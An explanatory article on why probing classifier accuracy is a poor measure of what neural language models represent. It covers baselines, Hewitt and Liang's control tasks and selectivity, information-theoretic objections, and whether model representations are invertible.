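# Why probing classifier accuracy is an unreliable measure of representation quality

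## What a probing experiment is and what its accuracy depends on

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property might be a word's part of speech, the length of a sentence or the tense of its main verb. The method took shape in research on language processing around 2015. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes probes as among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent. If a probe predicts a property well on examples it wasn't trained on, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the property, and many treat the probe's accuracy, the percentage of its predictions that are correct, as a measure of how well the network does so. But accuracy also depends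 on several things besides the network's representation of the property.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose engineers have trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using training data with no grammatical labels. A researcher wants to know whether the network nevertheless distinguishes nouns from verbs internally. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, uses this example of a sentiment model and part-of-speech tags.

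The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. The researcher then runs a collection of sentences through the network and records the output of one layer. A layer is a stage of the computation that takes a list of numbers from the stage before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are activations, and the whole list for a word is that word's activation vector, or representation, at that layer. If the layer outputs 512 numbers for each word, the sentence "The plot drags" yields three vectors of 512 numbers each.

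Each vector now gets a label, such as determiner, noun or verb. Human annotators or an automatic tagger can supply the labels. The researcher sets some of the labelled vectors aside and trains the probe on the rest. The probe receives only the vectors, not the words, and training changes the probe's weights but not the sentiment network's. The probe then labels the vectors set aside earlier, and the share it labels correctly is the probing accuracy.

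Most probes belong to one of two families. A linear probe computes a score for each tag by multiplying every activation by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. It then predicts the tag with the highest score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W holds one row of weights per tag, b holds the constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With 512 activations and 12 tags, the probe has 12 × 512 + 12 = 6,156 adjustable numbers. Training it is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck in an inferior solution.

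A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the tags. With one hidden layer, the formula becomes softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe learn rules that no weighted sum can express, such as "verb if exactly one of these two activations is high". In the example, a hidden layer of 512 units gives the probe about 269,000 adjustable numbers, more than forty times as many as the linear probe has.

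The choice of probe affects its accuracy. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, followed the steps above, but with translation systems instead of a sentiment model. They used a probe with one hidden layer, arguing that a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract useful information from a good representation. A linear probe gave similar trends but lower scores overall.

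### The four arguments

Belinkov writes the outcome of a probing experiment as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). PERF is the performance measure the researcher reports, usually accuracy. The probe, including its size and form, is g, and the original model is f, which in this example is the frozen sentiment network. D_O is the original dataset, the film reviews and verdicts that network was trained on. D_P is the probing dataset, the sentences with part-of-speech tags that the researcher uses to train and test the probe.

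D_O affects the score only through f, since the frozen weights already contain everything the reviews contributed. Listing it separately is still useful because a researcher comparing two networks may want to make a claim about their design, and two networks of identical design can differ because one was trained on film reviews and the other on product reviews.

### What a score of 87.8 means

Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 in a hypothetical probing experiment is high or low. That depends on what other methods could score on the same test. If 87 per cent of the words in the test set were nouns, a probe that ignored its input and always answered "noun" would score nearly as well. If the best possible tagger could reach only 88 per cent on the same words, 87.8 would be almost as good as a probe could get. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with a baseline, which is the score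 of a cruder method, and a skyline, which is an estimate of the best achievable score.

A real result very close to 87.8 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained MLP probes on sentence vectors. In one task, the probe had to tell whether the main verb was in the past or the present tense. It scored 87.9 on vectors from a convolutional network trained to translate English into French. The same study contains at least six numbers that this score could be compared with.

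| What the score of 87.9 may stand beside | Accuracy on the tense task (%) |
|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 50.0 |
| A classifier that has only the sentence's length | 56.5 |
| A classifier that has only weighted word counts | 77.7 |
| The same network with random weights | 78.2 |
| Share of labels that a human check found correct | 85.0 |
| The average of the sentence's word vectors | 89.1 |

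The network's vectors look rich in information about tense when the probe's accuracy is compared with that of a constant answer. The gain shrinks to about ten points when the baseline is the same probe applied to the network before any training. The last row weakens the impression further, because averaging the word vectors that the network takes as input, without the network itself, gives a higher score than the translation encoder does. Conneau and colleagues explain that averaging does so well because in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a rough tally of verb tenses is enough.

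The 85.0 was meant as a ceiling. An automatic parser supplied the tense labels, and one of the researchers checked 200 sentences and found 85 per cent of them correctly labelled. If that estimate is about right, a probe that agrees with the parser 87.9 per cent of the time must be reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

A model can also be much better than a baseline even when their accuracies are close. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted facts about countries, such as membership of the World Bank, from the word vectors of the countries' names. Their accuracy on yes-or-no facts was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for a baseline that always gave the more common answer. For cities the figures were 0.99 and 0.97. But most of these facts are false of most places, so the baseline was right largely because it answered "no", and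 Gupta and colleagues call its predictions useless. On the F-score, which gives credit only for finding the facts that are true, the baseline for countries scored 0.13 and their model scored 0.51.

### Where the method came from

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, ran one of the first probing experiments. The study compared six ways of turning words into vectors, across seven languages, by training a linear classifier to predict part of speech, case, gender, tense and other features from a single word's vector. A linear classifier of this kind divides the vector space into one convex region per class, a region without dents or holes, so Köhn concluded from high accuracy that the members of each class lie together in one such region. This inference is narrow and mostly holds up. Köhn also reported a majority baseline and an approximate upper bound for every task.

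The name "probe" came a year later from Alain and Bengio, who attached linear classifiers to every layer of image recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. Alain and Bengio already worried that a probe with too many features might overfit, which they wrote would make its measurements meaningless. In the same year, *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) proposed simple classification tasks for finding out what sentence vectors capture.

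Researchers soon drew broader conclusions from both high and low scores. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the property is not encoded there, or at least "not encoded in a useful way". They added that their findings might hold only for the datasets they had measured. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) studied networks that had learned to solve bracketed sums. They went further, taking high accuracy to indicate that the information was "indeed computed by the network" and low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state did not represent it.

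Low probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that a representation lacks the information. One of the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The probe scored 17.5 per cent on vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input sentence, which requires keeping the words in some form. It scored 88.8 per cent on vectors from the same network with random weights. Conneau and colleagues suggested that training had stored the words in a complex way, "not easily readable by our MLP".

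Probe accuracy on a single network can also depend on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes trained to label each piece black or white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the labels became "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the first set of labels could have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. Barez and colleagues now list it as an inappropriate use of probing to infer from low accuracy that a network does not represent something.

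### Quality, readability, extractability and presence

Part of the difficulty is that, as Belinkov observes, early papers used words such as "quality" and "readability" without defining them, and four of these words mean different things.

Presence is the weakest idea. A property is present in a representation if some procedure, however elaborate, could predict it better with the activations than without them. Information theory measures this with mutual information, which does not depend on how hard the property is to decode.

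Extractability, by contrast, is how easily a property can be decoded, given some limit on the probe or its training data. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and extractability with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the picture's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information as the photograph, but it doesn't help someone who needs to spot the lion quickly.

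Conneau and colleagues used the word "readability" for tense information, which in their experiments meant that an MLP probe could extract it. The later layers of the original model have different capabilities from the probe, so each may fail to decode information that the other can.

Quality is the vaguest of the four, because a representation is good or bad only for a particular purpose. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues treated their classifier's score as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations", which is reasonable for tagging words but not for other purposes. In their experiments, adding a second layer improved translation, but the second layer's vectors were worse for tagging than the first layer's. Belinkov considers absolute claims about quality hard to support, but thinks relative claims about extractability are feasible.

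### Confounders

A confounder here is anything that affects the score other than the representation's relation to the property. Each of the four arguments in PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) can introduce a confounder, and varying that argument while holding the other three as constant as possible shows how much the confounder matters.

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how often each tag appears in the probing dataset. If 60 per cent of the words are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" scores 60 per cent. Balancing the tags would sharply lower that score without changing any of the model's activations.

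Probe accuracy may depend on the size of the original model. A linear probe has eight times as many inputs when a layer has 4,096 activations as when it has 512. The wider network may score higher for that reason alone, even if neither network learned any grammar.

Some of the probe's held-out sentences may come from the original dataset, the reviews on which the sentiment model was trained. The model's activations may be more orderly for these sentences than for new text, in which case the probing accuracy overstates how well the same probe would do on sentences the model hasn't seen.

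Finally, accuracy depends on the probe itself. If each word can be identified from its vector, a large enough probe can learn from the labelled examples that "plot" is a noun. A high score then reflects the parts of speech that the probe memorized during training, and the sentiment model may never have separated nouns from verbs.

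## Whether the probe reads the property or learns it

If a representation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from the representation that it could have learned from the input. Memorizing each word's part of speech is one example. Stanford NLP's online article *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the problem with a camera. Engineers can train a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognize objects. A paper on the same research, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

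A simplified version of the article's toy example shows how a probe can mislead. Suppose linguists sort the words of a small language into three classes, Q, R and S, and a network outputs M for Q words and N for the rest. A probe that receives only M or N will confuse R with S, and its errors correctly suggest that the network does not separate them. Now suppose the network's output also identifies each word. The probe can then memorize from its labelled examples which N words are R and which are S. Its accuracy rises, and the results no longer show that the network treats R and S alike.

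### A task that a probe can solve only by memorizing

To solve this, Hewitt and Liang give the probe a second task, called a control task, that the network cannot have learned. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging starts from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English sentences that uses 45 tags.

The researcher randomly assigns one of the 45 tags to each word type (distinct word) in the collection, giving common tags a higher chance so that each tag stays about as frequent as in the real data. Every token (occurrence of a word) then receives the tag of its type, in both the training and held-out sentences. For example, if "plot" is assigned the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with the random tags, and measures its accuracy on the held-out sentences.

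The network cannot have learned these tags, because the researcher invented them. A probe can learn them, however, because each word keeps its tag from one sentence to the next. If the researcher drew a new tag for every token, nothing the probe memorized in training would help it with new sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. In Belinkov's notation, this is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand), where D_P,Rand is the probing dataset with random tags in place of the real ones. The network, its training data and the design of the probe are the same in both terms.

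### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its characters, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that add information from the surrounding words. Most experiments used the output of the first recurrent layer. The probes trained on up to 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences, and the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, except in experiments that used fewer.

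| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer, default settings | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

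With default settings, the MLP probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real parts of speech and by 21.6 points on randomly assigned ones. Its advantage on the real task could therefore come from its much greater ability to memorize. The linear probe also memorized, rather than only reading the representation. It gave the right random tag to 71.2 per cent of the held-out words, far more than guessing among 45 tags would give.

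ELMo may have contributed more than 4.5 of the MLP's 97.3 points, because the control task forces a probe to memorize and the real task may not. If ELMo's vectors for verbs have something in common, it may be easier for the MLP to learn one rule for all verbs than to memorize thousands of separate words. But low selectivity means that the probe could have reached a similar score by memorizing, so the score alone is weak evidence that ELMo distinguishes parts of speech.

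Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes made by ten linear probes and ten MLP probes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" could be either. The linear probe was better at recognizing singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected separate signs of plurality and of being a name, then combined them into a distinction of its own, but the experiment did not test this.

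### Which limits on the probe help

The last row of the table shows that an MLP probe needs very little capacity for this task. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the probe's control accuracy by 12.2 points but its real accuracy by only 0.1. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were far larger than necessary.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech. The experiments used 4,000 and 400 sentences, about 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the full set. A probe can learn a general rule from a modest number of examples, but it has to see each word at least once to learn that word's random tag. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the probe, also raised selectivity if the penalty had the right strength, which was hard to guess in advance.

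Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. It switches off a random share of the activations at each training step. At a rate of 40 per cent, it raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 but lowered the MLP's from 4.5 to 4.1 and that of an MLP with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Researchers use dropout against overfitting, which is when a model learns details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. But "plot" has the same random tag in the held-out sentences, so there is no particular reason why discouraging overfitting would discourage memorizing the tags. Stopping the training early also had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity.

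The results were less clear for dependency edge prediction, a harder task in which the probe must find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In "The plot drags", the head of "The" is "plot", and the head of "plot" is "drags". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. They used a bilinear probe rather than a linear one, scoring each pair of words by multiplying their activations together with a matrix of weights.

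| Probe for dependency edges | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default settings | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer, default settings | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Bilinear, with weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

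The study's text gives 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but its results table gives 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the one with dropout. Dropout thus helped the bilinear probe more than weight decay did, while weight decay helped the MLP more.

Weight decay made the MLP more selective but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3 to 90.5, below that of the bilinear probe with weight decay. An MLP with two hidden layers and dropout reached 94.7, the highest accuracy of any probe on this task, but its selectivity was only 1.3. Hewitt and Liang took the MLPs' lead in accuracy as a sign that ELMo holds some syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract. They accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer an MLP for this reason, as long as the researcher also tunes it for selectivity.

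### Comparing ELMo's two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same difference in accuracy, but the second layer had higher selectivity. They also tested an untrained network, a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. This layer mixes in the surrounding words but has learned nothing about how context affects grammar. In the table below, the control accuracies for the untrained network and the second layer were calculated by subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy.

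| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: control (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy (%) | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer leads the second by 0.6 points on accuracy but trails it by 5.4 on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A probe can probably recognize words more easily in the first layer, which is closer to ELMo's initial word vectors. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore come from easier word recognition rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

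The MLP probe's part-of-speech tagging accuracy was 97.1 on the untrained network and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech. But the probes on the second layer were worse at memorizing random tags. If they had less access to word identity and still tagged almost as well, they must have relied more on something else the layer had learned.

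This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much any probe used word identity on the real task. According to Stanford NLP's article, the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better. The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang's summary implies. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but with the bilinear probe on dependency edges, the first layer had higher accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 to 6.2).

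*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) revealed a problem with using selectivity for such comparisons. The study compared a linear probe and an MLP on the language model GPT-2 with a prompting method that has no separate classifier. This method placed 200 trainable vectors before the input and adjusted them until GPT-2 itself output the right tag. Prompting tagged 94.3 per cent of words correctly on the trained network. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights it scored 13.1 per cent, barely more than the 12.6 per cent it would get by always giving the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.9 per cent. By this test, prompting learned almost nothing on its own. Yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe.

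To find out why the two checks disagreed, Li and colleagues repeated the control task on the copy with random weights. The MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent, and the linear probe's fell from 48.8 to 35.8. Control accuracy would have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe's capacity to memorize, so it also depends on how easily the probe can recognize words in the representation.

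This does little harm when a researcher compares two probes on the same layer, because both work with the same vectors. Between layers or networks, though, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to recognize in one of them. Higher selectivity alone therefore doesn't show that a layer or network represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang interpreted the ELMo result in a similar way. Random weights also don't always change control accuracy in the same direction. They lowered it in GPT-2, but the untrained layer on top of ELMo had higher control accuracy than the trained layers. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

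In some comparisons, it hardly matters whether one uses raw accuracy or selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during the models' training. Control scores changed very little between points. For parts of speech and several other properties, the selectivity curve was nearly the raw accuracy curve shifted downwards, so both measures showed the models improving at about the same times.

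### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing experiments need controls but object to the design of the control task. They point out that it removes ambiguity from the language. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a tagger has to use the context. In the control task, "love" has the same tag in every sentence, so the context is irrelevant.

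They also show that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table, which needs no learned weights at all. If a word occurred in the training data, the table returns the tag it had there. For any other word, it returns the commonest tag. Its errors are the unseen words whose tag is not the commonest one, so

accuracy = 1 − (share of unseen words) × (1 − share of the commonest tag).

Suppose that 3 per cent of the words in the test sentences never appeared in training, and that the most common tag makes up 13 per cent of all tags. The table's accuracy is then 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4 per cent.

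Pimentel and colleagues' third objection is that choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language. People who know a language have memorized much of it, including thousands of individual words.

They also draw the opposite conclusion from Hewitt and Liang's own examples. The MLP mislabelled names such as "Systems" but made fewer mistakes overall than the linear probe, so they expect the more selective linear probe to misrepresent the network more often. They generally recommend using the most accurate probe available because they want to estimate how much information a representation holds, and for that purpose they see no difference between reading a property and learning it.

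The point about the lookup table is correct, but Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a memorizer could solve, and they noted the same ceiling themselves. The calculation is a stronger objection, because it shows that selectivity is of little use for judging a representation through a very powerful probe. With the numbers above, a probe that memorized perfectly and tagged 97.3 per cent of words correctly on the real task would have a selectivity of −0.1, however well the network represented parts of speech.

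The objection about memorization does not distinguish between what the original model memorized and what the probe memorized. If the model learned during training that "plot" is usually a noun, and its vector for "plot" resembles its vectors for other nouns, a probe with little capacity can detect the resemblance. If the probe instead learned this from its labelled examples, its accuracy on "plot" is not evidence about the model. Researchers studying the original model therefore have good reason to use control tasks, which are meant to detect memorization by the probe.

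The complaint about ambiguity is more serious. Only the real task requires context, while the control task may require more memorization because each word's label must be learned separately. The two accuracies therefore measure different kinds of difficulty, and selectivity, the difference between them, has no meaningful zero point. In the Pythia experiments of Wang and colleagues, selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties: a word's distance from its grammatical head and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on context, so the probes predicted random labels tied to words more accurately than the real ones. The models still seem to have learned something about both properties, since selectivity rose steadily during training. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their negative selectivity values.

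Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that learns the task. They began with the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that a probe minimizes in training, which is lower when the probe gives a higher probability to the correct tags. It equals

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tags before anyone sees the representation, I(T; R) is the mutual information between tags and representation, and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones given the representation. A low loss can come from a large I(T; R), which depends on the representation, or from a small KL, which depends on the probe. On a single representation, any difference in loss between two probes must come from KL. This supports the claim that a score reflects both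 the representation and the probe, but it does not separate a probe that memorizes from one that finds a general rule, because either can have a small KL.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity, computed from losses, estimates mutual information about as well as the control that Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, which randomizes the representations instead of the labels. The argument assumes that the random labels are independent of the representations. The researcher draws the labels independently, but each word then keeps its label, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label. If the labels were independent of ELMo's vectors, no probe could have reached 71.2 per cent on the control task, let alone 92.8.

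The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this strong agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as strongly, but those correlations are also low, between 0.06 and 0.18.

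Choosing the simplest possible probe does not settle the dispute. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that if simplicity is the only criterion, the best representation for tagging parts of speech is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one whose position identifies the word. This vector contains no grammatical information, but it makes the word's identity as easy to use as possible. A linear probe on one-hot vectors is in effect the lookup table described above, so a control task would reveal its ability to memorize despite its simplicity.

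High selectivity does not prove that a network represents the property in question, because random tags destroy every regularity in the data, not just the one under study. For example, many English adverbs end in "-ly". If a network's vectors preserve spelling, a probe can learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. This rule helps on the real task and is useless on the control task, so the probe would look selective even if the network had never grouped adverbs together. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a check on probing accuracy, and they go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

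### Words, pairs of words and whole sentences

Control tasks suit properties of single words because words recur. A probe that memorizes the random tag of "plot" in training can use it again when "plot" appears in the held-out sentences. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if every sentence had a random label, a probe could memorize the training labels perfectly and still do no better than chance on new sentences. Selectivity would then be roughly the probe's ordinary accuracy minus chance accuracy, and would not measure memorization. Belinkov likewise finds it unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences.

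In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, a study of six languages, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for parts of speech and applied it to seven language models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for all the languages except Igbo. They did not use control tasks for classifying news articles by topic, where the label belongs to a whole text, or for recognizing names, which can span several words. For those tasks, they compared the trained models with untrained networks.

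Researchers have extended control tasks beyond single words, but the results are hard to compare with the original ones. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a control task that gives a random label to each pair of word types. There are more pairs than single words, so the probe has more to memorize. A probe may therefore look more selective on a task about pairs than on a task about words only because its control task was harder.

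*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the idea to artificial sequences in which the correct label changes from one position to the next. Its control keeps each sequence of labels whole but assigns it to a different input. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, probes scored 49.8 to 50.2 per cent with these reassigned labels, against a baseline of 50.0, and almost 100 per cent with the real ones. This is good evidence that the real scores did not come from label frequency. It is weaker evidence about memorization, because the reassigned labels have no fixed link to the input symbols that the probe could carry over to new sequences.

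Another safeguard is to train and test the probe on non-overlapping sets of words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this for probes that predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. A probe that had only memorized the counts for its training words could not use them to predict the counts for new words, so the study omits control tasks as unnecessary.

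Selectivity can even be misleading with such a split, as some other experiments by Wang and colleagues show. They trained probes to predict numerical properties, such as word frequency, and measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. No word or word sequence that the probes had to score appeared in both the training and test data, so the control probes' R² was negative. Subtracting this negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's own R², and for some properties selectivity exceeded 1, the highest possible R².

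Using different words for training and testing is also harder for parts of speech than for letter counts. English has only a few determiners and pronouns, and they are among its most common words. If a researcher reserved "the" for the test data, the probe would have to learn what a determiner is from the few that remained.

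## Whether a representation can be judged by how much information it holds

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available because they see probing as a way to measure information. By the same reasoning, they argue that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces vectors that hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

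### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a word's tag before seeing anything else. If p(t) is the share of words that have tag t, the entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose half the words in a language are nouns, a quarter are verbs and a quarter are determiners. Then the entropy of a word's part of speech, T, is H(T) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

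Now suppose that a network outputs M for every noun and N for every other word. M leaves no doubt about the tag. N leaves verb and determiner equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the network outputs N half the time. The conditional entropy H(T|R), the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the representation, is therefore 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

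I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

In a real experiment, nobody knows the true probability of each tag given a vector, so nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe provides a substitute. It assigns each tag a probability q, and its cross-entropy loss, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q for the correct tags. This loss equals H(T|R) plus KL, the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. KL is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(T|R), and

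I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

In the tiny language, suppose the probe is certain that M means noun, but when it receives N it assigns a probability of ¾ to verbs and ¼ to determiners. Its loss is 0.60 bits instead of 0.50, so the estimate of the mutual information is 0.90 bits when the true value is 1. Any flaw in the probe lowers the estimate, and apart from sampling error the estimate cannot exceed the true value, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. The number of weights in the probe does not appear in the inequality, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to prefer a simple probe.

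The inequality holds for the loss on new data. A large probe can bring its training loss close to zero by memorizing, but memorizing does not help with words it has not seen. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes of different sizes, kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data, and measured its loss on separate test data.

The same reasoning does not apply to accuracy. In the tiny language, the flawed probe and a perfect probe, which can only guess between verb and determiner, both label 75 per cent of words correctly, although their losses differ by 0.10 bits.

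### The argument about BERT

The argument that BERT's vectors hold the same information as the sentence has two premises. One is that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because the set of sentences is countable and the set of possible vectors is uncountable, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share the same vectors. If this premise is true, an inverse function exists that turns BERT's vectors back into the sentence.

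The other premise is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function f, I(T;f(X)) ≤ I(T;X), so applying f to X can lose information about T but cannot add any.

The conclusion follows from applying this inequality twice. BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence S, so I(T;BERT(S)) ≤ I(T;S). The inverse function calculates the sentence from the vectors, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;BERT(S)). The two quantities must therefore be equal. Likewise, a sentence encrypted with a reversible cipher still holds all the grammatical information of the original, however hard it is to read.

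This proof does not depend on what BERT has learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore give all such networks the same score, which would depend only on how far a sentence determines its tags, a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and write that under their definition the search for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical".

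Barez and colleagues still write that high probe accuracy indicates that information is present. That is true, but if the argument is sound, the input already contained that information. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent what lies ahead, accepts that a model's activations contain no new information in this sense, and instead examines how the model organizes and uses the information it received.

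### Do different sentences always get different vectors?

The comparison of countable and uncountable sets shows only that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own. The same vectors are available to a network that outputs only zeros, but it uses just one of them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors in a decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right design used by most current language models. They treat the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability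 of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the final vectors of 100,000 texts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per test, and found no two identical. Their theorem does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions, but it makes the assumption about BERT more plausible.

The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues also set rounding aside. But computers round numbers, and Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that the vectors for some pairs of sequences get ever closer as the sequences grow longer. They gave the model Gemma 7B a row of 1s and the same row with an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors was close to the smallest the computer could represent.

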